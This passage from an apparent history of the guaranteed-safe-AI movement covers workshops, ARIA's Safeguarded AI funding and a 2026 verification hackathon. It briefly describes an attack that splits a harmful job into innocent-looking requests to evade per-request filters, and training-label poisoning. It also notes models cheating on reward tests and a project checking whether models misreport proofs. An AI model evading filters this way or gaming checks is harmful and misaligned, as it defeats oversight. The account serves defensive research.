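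Dougherty moved to Washington, DC, and by early 2026 had started another reading group there. It met in person and covered AI security, which Dougherty had already made the newsletter's subject. People who wanted to join had to contact Dougherty. The group was more a fresh start than a revival of the paper club, whose members had met online from different cities.

Some conversation also took place on chat platforms. Dougherty advertised the Proof Scaling Meeting in the Lean users' Zulip chat and heard over Discord that a grant-maker was pessimistic about GSAI. It is unclear whether members had a chat channel devoted to GSAI. The mailing list was still in use in May 2026, when Lummis sent another seminar invitation.

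## Sessions at alignment workshops and verification conferences

The mailing list and the seminar mostly reached people who had already heard of GSAI, so supporters had to speak at larger events to reach others. At alignment workshops they met people who worried about powerful AI but rarely wrote proofs. Verification conferences introduced them to people who wrote proofs professionally, though rarely about powerful AI.

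### FAR.AI's alignment workshops

FAR.AI, which hosted the workshop that led to the position paper, also runs the Alignment Workshop series, usually just before a big machine-learning conference. Max Tegmark spoke at the one in New Orleans in December 2023, five months before the term GSAI became public. He described a small experiment in which he and Ziming Liu turned what a neural network had learned into code they could verify.

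They trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then studied the network and wrote Python code that did the same job, and they used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers much longer than those in training. Such a proof is possible because of how schoolbook addition works. At each position, the program adds two digits a and b and a carry c, writes down a digit s and passes on a new carry c′, so that a + b + c = s + 2c′. If this holds at every position, the digits written so far and the outstanding carry together represent the sum of the parts of the two numbers read so far, however long the numbers are. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many pairs of numbers. But addition is an ideal case, since nobody disputes what the right answer is.

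Tegmark also proposed a law banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell a drug without figures on its side effects.

The next workshop took place in Vienna on 21 July 2024, ten weeks after the position paper. FAR.AI's *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) lists GSAI first among six topics that the 129 participants discussed, but only one of the 11 invited talks, by Stuart Russell, was on GSAI. He compared adding safety measures to existing AI systems to taming an alien technology, and wanted engineers to design AI for safety from the start, as they do in aviation and nuclear power. He argued for this goal but offered no new method for reaching it. None of the five members of the programme committee, including Adam Gleave, who ran FAR.AI, had signed the position paper.

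Nicholas Carlini spoke in the same session about attempts to protect neural networks from deliberately altered inputs. Researchers had published thousands of papers on this in a decade but had made little progress. Carlini urged alignment researchers to choose their problems and tests more carefully. Two years later he co-authored Anthropic's paper on verifying open-source libraries.

GSAI did not keep its place in the series.

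| Workshop | GSAI among the listed topics | Related talks |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, December 2023 | No (the term was not yet public) | Tegmark |
| Vienna, July 2024 | Yes | Russell |
| Santa Cruz, October 2024 | No | None known |
| Singapore, April 2025 | No | Bengio |
| San Diego, December 2025 | No | Tegmark, Bengio |
| London, March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Seoul, July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

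The Santa Cruz workshop took place three months after Vienna. In *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, Tan (2024) listed the workshop's main themes as evaluation, robustness, interpretability and governance. FAR.AI's *Past Events* also lists safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Safety cases come from the industries that Russell held up as models, but they can rest on test results and expert judgment as well as proofs. They were better represented than GSAI at these workshops, with two talks in Singapore and one in San Diego.

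The Singapore workshop had over 150 participants and the one in San Diego over 300. FAR.AI's *All Recordings* lists 29 talks from the first and 32 from the second, sorted by topic. AI control and oversight share a category, but GSAI has none. Tegmark's San Diego talk was about software, but FAR.AI filed it under "Governance & Policy" rather than the category for security and verification.

That talk had the same title as the one in New Orleans, "Provably Safe AI", but a more modest goal. Tegmark had spoken in 2023 of making a nuclear war or a designer pandemic physically impossible. In 2025 he promoted "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. His group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were using vericoding tools to verify the messaging app Signal. He expected AI's success rate at this work to rise quickly, and Anthropic's results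 in October 2026 confirmed this.

Tegmark still hoped to replace powerful neural networks with verified programs. He conjectured that as AI became more intelligent, it could write down a growing share of what it knows as code, since cats can write down none of what they know and people can write down a modest part. But two cases are weak evidence of a trend. People can do long division and recognise faces, but have found only long division easy to write down, so a very capable AI might also have many skills that no one could specify as a program.

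Other supporters also turned to software security. In his talk *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) argued that AI could make up for the shortage of verification specialists at a time when AI-written code was spreading. He probably gave the talk at FAR.AI's security forum in Paris that February.

The words "guaranteed safety" appeared once more at an alignment event, CHAI's June 2025 workshop, which had a session on "Robustness & Guaranteed Safety". The session apparently ran at the same time as talks on misaligned models by Owain Evans, Ryan Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger. Its first talk was about trustworthy alignment of language models, which didn't require the GSAI framework.

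### A week on guarantees for language models

In April 2025, a month after the GSAI summit, the Simons Institute in Berkeley and IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montréal, ran a five-day workshop called "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs" (large language models). Yoshua Bengio organised it with Siva Reddy, Sasha Rush and Umesh Vazirani. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists 23 talks, compared with nine listed speakers at the summit.

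Most of the talks covered jailbreaks, monitoring, interpretability and negotiations between AI systems rather than guarantees, despite the title. IVADO's later account of the event, *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), includes formal guarantees as one of six themes. David Dalrymple spoke on workflows for Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that uses the GSAI framework. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether methods for supervising AI could give "asymptotic" guarantees, which hold in the limit. These resemble the weakest of Nora Ammann's three grades, a proof that an estimate would eventually converge on a correct bound.

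Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center spoke on probabilistic guarantees that use a model's internals. These are meant to address failures that are too rare for testing to find. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100 million. A million test conversations would show no failure 99% of the time, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about one disaster each day.

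A million clean tests would not prove much either. If failures have probability p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when p = 3/n. The tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above three in a million, and that rate would mean 300 disasters a day. Hilton's approach is to study how the signals inside the network vary on ordinary inputs and estimate how often they would combine to produce the bad output. This could give a useful number where testing gives none, but the number would still be an estimate rather than a proof, and it would cover only what the model writes, without measuring what happens afterwards.

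### A network's property and the safety of a system

Verification researchers who work on AI usually ask whether a trained network has a stated property, which is a narrower question than GSAI researchers ask. Most such properties have the form "for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) is in a set Y". The standard example is robustness to changes in the input. X might contain every image that differs from a photo of a stop sign by at most a tiny amount in each pixel, and Y might contain only the answer "stop sign".

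The water tank can show how a verifier proves such a property. Suppose a network with two neurons controls the valve. One neuron outputs how far the reading is above 9, the other how far it is above 9.5, and each outputs zero below its threshold. The network takes 5 times the first output, subtracts 6 times the second, and shuts the valve if the result is positive. The verifier must prove that the network shuts the valve at every reading from 9.5 to 10.

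The verifier can't test infinitely many readings, so it calculates with ranges. The first term is between 2.5 and 5 and the second between 0 and 3, so the result is at least 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that it is always positive. This bound is too low because it combines the lowest first term with the highest second term, which occur at different readings. The verifier then splits the range at 9.75. The result is at least 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 in the lower half and at least 3.75 − 3 = 0.75 in the upper half. Both are positive, which completes the proof. Many real tools combine bounds and splitting, but a large network may need so many splits that the tool runs out of time.

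This proof covers only the network, so if the pipe is wider than the engineer thought, the network still has the property but the tank can overflow. To show that the tank is safe, the engineer has to study the whole loop, in which the network sets the valve, the level changes and the network takes another reading. Let F(x, u) be the set of levels that could follow level x after the valve setting u. The engineer must then prove that every sequence of levels with xₜ₊₁ in F(xₜ, f(xₜ)) stays between 3 and 10. F is the world model and the two limits are the safety specification, neither of which is needed for network verification.

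Robustness is even further from safety. A network that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust. A proof about tiny changes to pixels doesn't cover a snow-covered sign, or a car that recognises the sign but fails to brake.

A network property can still be one step in a larger proof, as it was in Samuel Teuber's seminar talk on aircraft collision avoidance.

### The Symposium on AI Verification

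Researchers who verify neural networks meet annually at the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which grew out of two older workshops. Its eighth edition took place in Zagreb on 21–22 July 2025, alongside the conference on Computer Aided Verification. In *Preface*, the organisers Giacobbe and Lukina (2026) report 28 submissions, 13 accepted papers, more than 20 posters and six invited talks. Ammann, by then at ARIA, gave one of the talks. Someone at PIBBSS had advertised the symposium on the GSAI mailing list in February, so each community knew about the other.

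SAIV also hosts a competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the Zagreb round, in which eight teams entered tools for 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network and a property, both in standard file formats. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, and the teams must choose their settings before they see the final problems.

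These rules are fairer than anything GSAI has for comparing its methods. They are possible because each problem specifies the property to prove, so nobody has to argue about what safety means. The competition rewards the tool that proves the most in the time allowed, but doesn't reward finding a property more worth proving.

The 2026 edition, in Lisbon on 24–25 July, was bigger. Schweitzer Online's *AI Verification* lists 34 submissions and 17 full papers, plus four papers from the competition. The symposium was part of a large federation of logic conferences, and DMANET's *2nd CfP* (2026) announced a new track for work also submitted to the federation's other conferences. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still judged the tools by their speed and the size of the problems they could handle. One invited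 speaker, Lenka Tětková, talked about interpreting and steering a network's internal workings. SAIV was growing, but on its own subject, and GSAI took part by invitation.

### VerifAI and the formal-methods conferences

ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, began in Singapore in April 2025, the day after FAR.AI's workshop there. It included a new one-day workshop on generative AI and verification, with six keynotes and 32 papers. The organisers, Lee, Zhao and colleagues, wrote in *VerifAI* that they wanted to bring together language models, which improve with more data and computing power but offer no guarantees, and formal tools, which give guarantees but are hard to scale up.

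One of the four papers chosen for a talk was about label poisoning, in which an attacker secretly changes some of the answers in a network's training data. Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam and three co-authors worked out exactly how much of this a prediction can withstand. Suppose a much simpler classifier, a spam filter, takes a vote among the nine training messages most similar to a new one, and seven of them are labeled "spam". If the attacker changes two of those labels, "spam" still wins by five to four, but if the attacker changes three, it loses. The exact certificate for this message is therefore two changes. The calculation is much harder for a neural network, because every changed label affects the whole of training. The certificate shows only that the prediction would stay the same, not that it is correct.

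None of the 32 titles mentions GSAI or world models. Joshua Tenenbaum and Sanjit Seshia, who signed the position paper, co-authored papers there, as did Dawn Song and Luke Ong, who had spoken at the summit. A few papers concerned physical systems. One was about "string stability", which means that when the first car in a convoy brakes, the disturbance doesn't grow as it passes down the line. This is a real safety property, and it requires a model of how cars move. Such work was close to GSAI without the name, as the water-tank research had been in 2019.

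The workshop returned in April 2026 with at least 33 papers. No author listed in *VerifAI-2* had signed the position paper, but Gagandeep Singh, who co-wrote three of the workshop papers, spoke at the GSAI seminar a few weeks later.

Miyazono's nonprofit, Atlas Computing, wanted to create a conference for people who work on both formal methods and AI. According to *Atlas Computing updates*, it postponed a smaller event in favour of "something bigger" and tentatively scheduled an "FMxAI Conference" in the San Francisco Bay Area for 3–5 October 2025. It is unclear whether the conference took place.

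*Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design 2025* (FMCAD) met in October 2025 at the headquarters of the research institute SRI. It was the 25th conference in a series that began in 1996 and is mostly about hardware and software. The programme on EasyChair lists a session on neural networks and language models, where Teuber presented work on safe control with rounded numbers. Computers use rounded numbers, but proofs about controllers usually assume exact arithmetic.

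Suppose the water tank's controller rounds its readings to one decimal place. A level of 9.52 becomes 9.5, which isn't above the threshold, so the valve may stay open. A minute later the level could be 10.02. Adding the largest rounding error, e, to the condition on the upper threshold fixes this, and the condition becomes h + rT + e ≤ 10. With e = 0.05, the threshold must drop from 9.5 to 9.45. Teuber's problem was harder because his controllers were neural networks, in which rounding errors can build up from one layer to the next.

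In 2026 several people with links to GSAI gave prominent talks at such conferences. Singh gave a keynote on certifying the safety of frontier AI at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages, a month after his seminar talk on the same subject. Clark Barrett, a signatory, gave an invited talk at FMCAD on a platform for AI-assisted verification in Lean. Alessandro Abate, another signatory, spoke at TASE 2026, a software-engineering symposium, about using neural networks to produce proofs.

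### "Trust, Verified" at Stanford

Barrett is also one of three directors of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which chose "Trust, Verified" as the theme of its annual meeting on 5 October 2026. The advance programme in the center's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* uses "verified" in its everyday sense. It lists eight main talks, on subjects such as stress-testing, safeguards and the evaluation of AI companions, and none on GSAI or formal proof.

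Hamed Hassani of the University of Pennsylvania was to speak about attacks that use several AI agents. An attacker can divide a harmful job into parts that each look innocent, and a filter that checks each request separately will let them all through. A "stateful" defence keeps track of earlier requests and can detect the harmful job they form together, but unlike a verifier, it provides no proof that it will catch every combination.

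Sydney Katz and Robert Moss gave the talk closest to GSAI's aims, on continuously monitoring a system's safety once it is in use. They founded Valgo to assess the risks of robots and other physical AI systems for insurers. An insurer needs to know how likely a machine is to cause harm in the real world, the same probability that GSAI's supporters want to bound. Before founding Valgo, Moss helped develop the aircraft collision-avoidance system that is now a worldwide standard.

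## The UK Safeguarded AI programme as funder and convener

Safeguarded AI is far larger than anything else in the GSAI community. ARIA (2024) committed £59 million to it over four years. The programme has paid verification researchers, mathematicians and lawyers to work on world models, specifications and verifiers. It has also given jobs to several people who organised or spoke at the community's events. Since late 2025 it has dropped much of its original plan, and it is due to end in December 2027.

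### The plan and the money

David Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", designed the programme and published its thesis in early 2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann recalls two aims. The first was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The second, a political aim, was for that success to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions before they take effect.

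ARIA divided the work into three technical areas:

- Scaffolding: a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.
- Machine learning: using frontier AI to help experts build world models and to train systems that could pass verification.
- Applications: showing that a safeguarded AI system is worth money in a critical setting, such as an electricity grid.

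The first call, for theory, opened on 11 April 2024, the day of the first GSAI seminar. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) lists up to £3.5 million for the first year and an expected 10 to 16 awards. ARIA ended up with 22 projects. A call for software developers followed in February 2025, with £14.2 million for three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). By April 2025, ARIA had also chosen nine teams to prepare applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

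| Area | Money | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | up to £3.5m for the first year | 22 |
| Tools and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 expected |
| Law, economics and social science | unclear | 6 |
| Machine learning | £18m planned for one organisation | up to 5 to write proposals; no final award |
| Physical applications, first phase | unclear | 9 |
| Cybersecurity | £20m offered, £22m awarded | 8 |

### Category theorists and a shared language

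Few of the theory teams came from AI safety. Nine of the 22 project titles in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* use terms from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how things combine. Most of the others are about probability, programming languages or verification. Alessandro Abate of Oxford is the only project leader who signed the GSAI position paper. Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked on the mathematics of AI alignment for years, led another project. The programme brought in more outsiders than any meeting or seminar had, though it paid them to take part.

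The water tank shows why the programme wanted category theorists. The water level changes continuously, the valve is either open or shut, the gauge readings contain random errors, and a neural network may control the tank. Engineers have good modelling languages for each of these, such as differential equations for the water and automata for the valve, but a proof about the whole tank needs a single model that covers all four.

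The model must also handle two kinds of ignorance. If the engineer knows that the gauge is wrong by 0.1 one time in ten, they can calculate with that probability. If they know only that the inflow is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, they have no probability to use, and the guarantee has to hold for every rate in the range. The programme's goal is a language that can express both, and that lets people combine models of separate parts without redoing all the proofs.

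ARIA asked the theory teams to produce a single "dissertation-length definition" of such languages. This gave them a concrete reason to work together that people meeting at a seminar don't have. The task was also very ambitious. In May 2026, two years after the call, Ammann still described the definition as something the programme aimed to deliver. She compared it to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases.

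The six teams in law, economics and social science had stronger ties to AI policy. According to ARIA, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI worked on AI that follows the law, and Markus Brill of the University of Warwick worked on combining people's conflicting safety preferences. Brill's problem arises whenever society has to choose a safety specification.

### What one grant paid for

Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham received a theory grant to work on supermartingale certificates, which are proofs that the probability of something bad happening is below some limit.

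Suppose a pump drains the tank from a level of 5 and switches off when the level reaches 3. Each minute the level falls by 1 with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 a surge makes it rise by 1. The engineer wants to know how likely the water is to reach 10 before the pump switches off.

A certificate addresses this by assigning each level x a danger score, here V(x) = 2^(x−10). The score is never negative and equals 1 at level 10. It also stays the same on average from one minute to the next, because a rise doubles it and a fall halves it, making the average next score ⅓ × 2V + ⅔ × ½V = V.

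The score starts at V(5) = 1/32, so its average at the end can't be more than 1/32. Every run that reaches 10 ends with a score of 1, and no run ends with less than 0, so at most one run in 32, or about 3.1%, can reach 10. The exact probability is 3/127, or about 2.4%. The certificate overestimates the risk a little, but for a complicated system, checking it is much easier than calculating the exact answer.

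No one could write the score by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, so researchers train a second neural network to act as the score. A checker then tests whether the conditions hold in every possible state. If they fail in one, the checker returns that state as a counterexample and training resumes. The guarantee depends only on the checker and the world model.

Giacobbe's project extends such certificates to temporal logic, a language for requirements about the order of events, such as "whenever the level passes 9, it later falls below 8."

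Giacobbe came to this work from verification research. In 2021, three years before ARIA's first grants, he published a paper with Abate and two others on neural networks that certify a system's stability. ARIA's money therefore extended an existing line of work and brought it into an AI safety programme. Giacobbe also co-organised the verification symposium in Zagreb where Ammann spoke in 2025, and he shared a second grant, for checking an AI system's safety without exposing private data.

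The funding for applications went to people even further from AI safety. HASH, a software start-up, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of how drugs move through those chains. According to ARIA, it was still developing and testing products with industrial partners in autumn 2026. HASH also leads the programme's research on how people and AI can write and review formal models together, as its chief executive explains (Vilkinsons, 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*).

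### Meetings and jobs

ARIA brought its grant-holders together in person. Good with AI's *Meet the people leading on AI safety* describes two days at the University of York with ARIA's staff and the scaffolding teams. The cybersecurity teams will have two events of their own to show their work and meet possible users. ARIA also holds regular gatherings for grant-holders from all its programmes.

These meetings are much more likely than the seminar to produce joint research, because the participants already have salaries and a common task. Two theory grant-holders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability proofs for separate parts of a system. But the meetings are for grant-holders, so a doctoral student who found GSAI through the newsletter would get little from them. ARIA is not known to have paid for the summit or the seminar.

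The programme's staff link it more closely to the rest of the community. Ammann co-organised the 2025 summit while working for the programme. Agustín Martinez Suñé, who had spoken at the GSAI seminar, was its science and technology lead by October 2026. He also co-runs AISAR, an AI safety fellowship, and Ammann gave a talk on Safeguarded AI in its seminar series. AISAR Seminars' *Safeguarded AI* lists 15 attendees, though this may be the number of registrations.

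Ammann also has a stream on founding organisations and building fields at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

ARIA originally planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit for the machine-learning area. It wanted the non-profit to have strong governance and security because it would be developing powerful AI. ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, but stopped the competition in autumn 2025, shortly before the deadline.

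Dalrymple gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the new organisation was meant to develop, such as helping to write formal models and proofs. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants, and the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

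This was hard on teams that had spent months on their proposals, but the forecast behind it has held up well, as Anthropic's work on open-source libraries showed in October 2026. An organisation founded in early 2026 would have spent its first year trying to catch up with models that anyone could pay to use.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple wanted them to cover software, hardware and multi-agent AI systems as well as machinery. He also expected AI companies to use them in training. A model rewarded for passing a few tests can learn to cheat on them, but a proof has to cover every case, which makes cheating much harder.

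In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications. The nine existing projects could finish, and a few might get extensions. ARIA's explanation concerned the gatekeeper. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of using AI than an ordinary chatbot, and had thought that companies might not make dangerous, dual-use AI openly available. It wrote that AI had progressed so fast that this was no longer true.

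### A new director and a new thesis

Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser in early 2026, and Ammann took over as programme director. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026) still introduced her as a technical specialist on 7 January. ARIA presented the change as Dalrymple's decision after he launched the programme and laid its technical foundations. Ammann had worked on it since before it began and, according to ARIA, had "effectively been running" it alongside him. Contracts and funding for the scaffolding teams didn't change.

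Safeguarded AI is the only activity so far that has kept going, which is much easier for an agency with permanent staff and signed contracts than for a volunteer.

ARIA's page listed Ammann as programme director in mid-October 2026, but the team list of 23 November omitted her. The page still included the announcement of her appointment and listed no successor, so the omission may not mean anything.

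Ammann published version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. It has two technical areas, tooling and applications. She says the programme will now concentrate on making society more resilient to AI, both because of the pace of AI and because international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time.

The revised thesis still calls for the world models, specifications and certificates of GSAI. One example it gives of a specification is an upper bound on how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The thesis no longer aims to make all powerful AI pass through such a system. It mentions guaranteed safe AI by name only in its reading list, which includes the position paper.

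### The call on cyberattack

The first big test of the new direction was a £20 million funding call for verified security software, published on 20 May 2026, six months after Dougherty turned the newsletter towards AI security.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) argues that attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software. A defender has to protect every entry point, while an attacker needs only one. But an attack over a network works by making code do something its designers did not intend. If the designers specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit.

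The obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it takes. The proof for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA thinks AI can reduce this labour, and cites the benchmark that Theodore Ehrenborg had presented at the GSAI seminar in March. It also cites papers by Miyazono and Clark Barrett, so the community's research had some influence on how public money was spent.

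In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter encouraging people to apply, Ammann explains that using AI to find and repair bugs isn't enough, because better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, while defenders must also install the repairs on old machines that can't easily be switched off. She compares the task to the preparations for the millennium bug. She concedes that writing the right specification for a real system remains "genuinely hard", which was Mike Dodds's main warning at the Proof Scaling Meeting.

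The argument is also limited in scope, because it excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of the cost.

The call offered about £2.5–3.5 million each to between three and six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and £2–3 million to one "red team", which attacks it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build for six weeks, the red team spends a week trying to break every system, and the blue teams spend the last week studying its report and choosing a harder target. The programme needs a red team because a proof cannot show what the specification left out. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, so the blue teams cannot rely on secrecy to protect their systems.

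Applications for the first batch closed on 1 July 2026. By mid-October ARIA had announced eight projects, at least one more than the call had allowed for, and put their total funding at £22 million, which exceeded the call's £20 million budget. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA continues to accept proposals from blue teams and reviews them in quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the first cut-off after July.

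These grants will create fewer jobs than their size suggests. ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people, so the eight projects may employ only 20 or 30. It also expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over the eight cycles that fit between September 2026 and November 2027, that could reach £1.6 million per team, more than half of the average award.

### What would stop without ARIA

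The seminar, the newsletter and the mailing list would probably survive the end of Safeguarded AI, since none is known to depend on the programme's money. The research would suffer more. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the 22 theory grants as closed, including Kosoy's, and at least 11 as active. Most of the grant leaders have university posts and could continue their mathematics, but they would lose the shared task and the meetings. The people ARIA pays to build the tools would need another employer.

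Other funding on this scale exists, but most of it is for security or for AI that writes proofs. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK government announced £130 million for AI cyber defence in October 2026, although it is unclear whether any of this will pay for formal methods. Harmonic raised more in a single funding round than Safeguarded AI's whole budget. In early 2026, ARIA opened Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million. *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research* (Almeida, 2026) says the programme is about how AI agents acting for different people can trust each other. It would keep some related research going, but it has the same funder as Safeguarded AI.

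No comparable fund is known for formal models of the physical world and specifications of harm. The bid to the US National Science Foundation had failed, and Dougherty found most AI safety funders uninterested. GSAI therefore depends on ARIA most for these models and specifications, which set it apart from software verification.

This makes the shift to cybersecurity harder to justify by ARIA's own standard of funding work that is unlikely to happen without it. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to verify software, and Anthropic and Theorem have already started. Nobody else was ready to take over the second round on power grids and clinical trials. In ARIA's defence, it kept the theory and tools, which can be applied to physical systems later, and attacks on software are an urgent problem now. The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as future subjects, and Ammann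 leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

The tools will be open-source or under similarly permissive licences by default, so other people could continue the work. But someone has to maintain such software, document it and settle disputes about its standards. When the programme had 19 months left, Ammann listed how to arrange this among its open questions.

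## The 2026 hackathon and fellowship

In May 2026 two nonprofits, Apart Research and Atlas Computing, held the Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon and recruited people for a part-time fellowship on the same subject. These gave newcomers their first organised way to try the work themselves. Until then they could watch the seminar, read the newsletter or write to the mailing list, but ARIA's grants mostly went to people who already had research posts or companies.

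According to its *About* page, Apart Research runs weekend hackathons called sprints, which anyone can enter, and fellowships that help people turn promising ideas into finished research. Its own researchers study manipulation by AI rather than formal methods.

Atlas, which Evan Miyazono runs, had worked on the subject for at least two years. *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, a talk dated 22 May 2024, presents a roadmap by Atlas and the Topos Institute, a research centre for applied category theory. The two organisations thought formal verification was the best way to protect society's computer systems from attack by people or AI, and that AI-assisted coding could make it widespread. The talk came less than two weeks after the GSAI position paper, so Atlas did not take up secure software as a fallback from a more ambitious plan. There is no known earlier hackathon on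 the subject.

### Four tracks

The hackathon ran from Friday 22 May to Sunday 24 May. Organisers streamed briefings to local sites, where teams built prototypes over the weekend. *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon* (2026), an invitation to one of these sites from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the four tracks. That site's venue, Ω Labs, is probably connected to Horizon Omega, the Montréal nonprofit that runs the GSAI seminar.

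Apart Research lists nine projects dated 25 May, the day after the hackathon. Their subjects match the hackathon's tracks, so the projects almost certainly came from it.

The specification elicitation track was about extracting a formal specification from documents, old code or vague requirements. One team tried this on Python's groupby function, which groups neighbouring equal items. Given A, A, B, A, it returns three groups rather than two, because the last A isn't next to the others. Someone who wants one group per letter has to sort the list first, but the function's built-in help text doesn't mention this. The team's tool, Chorus, inferred the missing rule from how other programs use the function in 30 places. It used a language model only to translate the rule into English and a draft Lean specification.

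Chorus treats each of these uses as weak evidence and compares code close to the function's authors, such as their tests, with outside programs. But common practice isn't always a requirement. For example, a program that counts runs of repeated letters deliberately gives groupby an unsorted list, and the rule requiring sorted input would wrongly forbid that.

The specification validation track was for checking that a specification captures what people want. One team used access to dangerous biological data as its test case. Suppose a researcher may open a file only with clearance, training and an unexpired approval, but an AI's draft specification leaves out the expiry date. A few handwritten tests could miss the error if everyone in them has a current approval. The team added a solver, a program that searches for cases meeting logical conditions, which can find a case where the researcher's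 approval has expired.

The team tried this on 30 simulated AI drafts and 60 specifications with deliberate errors. Small handwritten test suites caught 63.3% of the faults, and the full set of checks caught 98.9%. When the team fed the counterexamples back, the system repaired 29 of the 30 drafts. These are excellent results, but the researchers knew the intended policy and could compare each draft with it. In a real laboratory, the policy may be ambiguous or incomplete.

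Another validation project made small changes to verified programs and checked whether they still met the specification. Suppose a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the answer be at least as large as every item. A program that adds 1 to the correct answer would still pass, which shows that the specification should also require the answer to be in the list. Some changes don't affect what a program does, so passing after such a change doesn't reveal a gap in the specification. The team used a solver to filter these out and a language model to examine the rest.

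In the track on specification-driven development, also called vericoding, teams started with a specification and used it to generate and rank programs. This can expose ambiguities before anyone writes code. For example, a request for the second-largest number in the list 5, 5, 3 could mean 5 or 3. One team built a pipeline with a specification generator, a distinguisher that challenges the specifications, a stand-in for the user, and a coder. The pipeline raised the share of hidden tests passed from 73.3% to 96.2%. The team chose tasks with hidden special cases, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

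The last track was about attacking the proof tools themselves. One suggested task was to "fuzz" the kernel of a proof assistant, the core that checks each step, by feeding it many random or malformed inputs. If a single bug let the kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1, anyone could multiply both sides by x − 5 and get 0 = x − 5. In the water tank example, this would "prove" that the level is always 5, even if the tank were overflowing.

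### Fifty programs and a second opinion

One project tested whether one AI could help another write verified programs. The team took 50 tasks in the verification language Dafny from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). In the usual method, a language model writes a program and a proof, the verifier returns an error if the proof fails, and the model tries again. The team added an "oracle", another language model that looks for a counterexample, an input on which the program goes wrong.

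Suppose the program should find the largest number in a list and starts with 0 as its best answer so far. It works on the list 4, 7, 2 but returns 0 for −3, −1, because neither number is larger than 0. The verifier might report only that it could not prove the answer was in the list. The oracle could give −3, −1 as a failing input, which makes the mistake obvious.

With Anthropic's Sonnet in both roles, the number of tasks solved within two attempts rose from 33 to 36 (66% to 72%). The final pass rate didn't change. Of the 42 tasks solved both with and without the oracle, nine took fewer attempts with it, six took more and 27 took the same number. This is very weak evidence that the oracle helped, because a split at least this favourable would occur about 30% of the time if the oracle made no difference.

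The team then replaced the oracle with Opus, a stronger Anthropic model, and solved one task that had failed in every earlier condition. The proof needed a lemma (a separately proved fact) that the program never called. Opus identified the missing call, whereas Sonnet could identify only that the verifier had timed out.

This task needed a different kind of help because a correct program with an incomplete proof has no counterexample to find. The oracle has to analyze the proof instead. The team concluded that an oracle's quality matters more than having one at all, which is plausible, but the only evidence is one task out of 50.

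### Hollow proofs

*Hollow Proofs*, another of the nine projects, used a verifier to test whether language models are honest about their own work. Honesty is hard to measure because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. When the work is a proof, a program can check whether it is correct.

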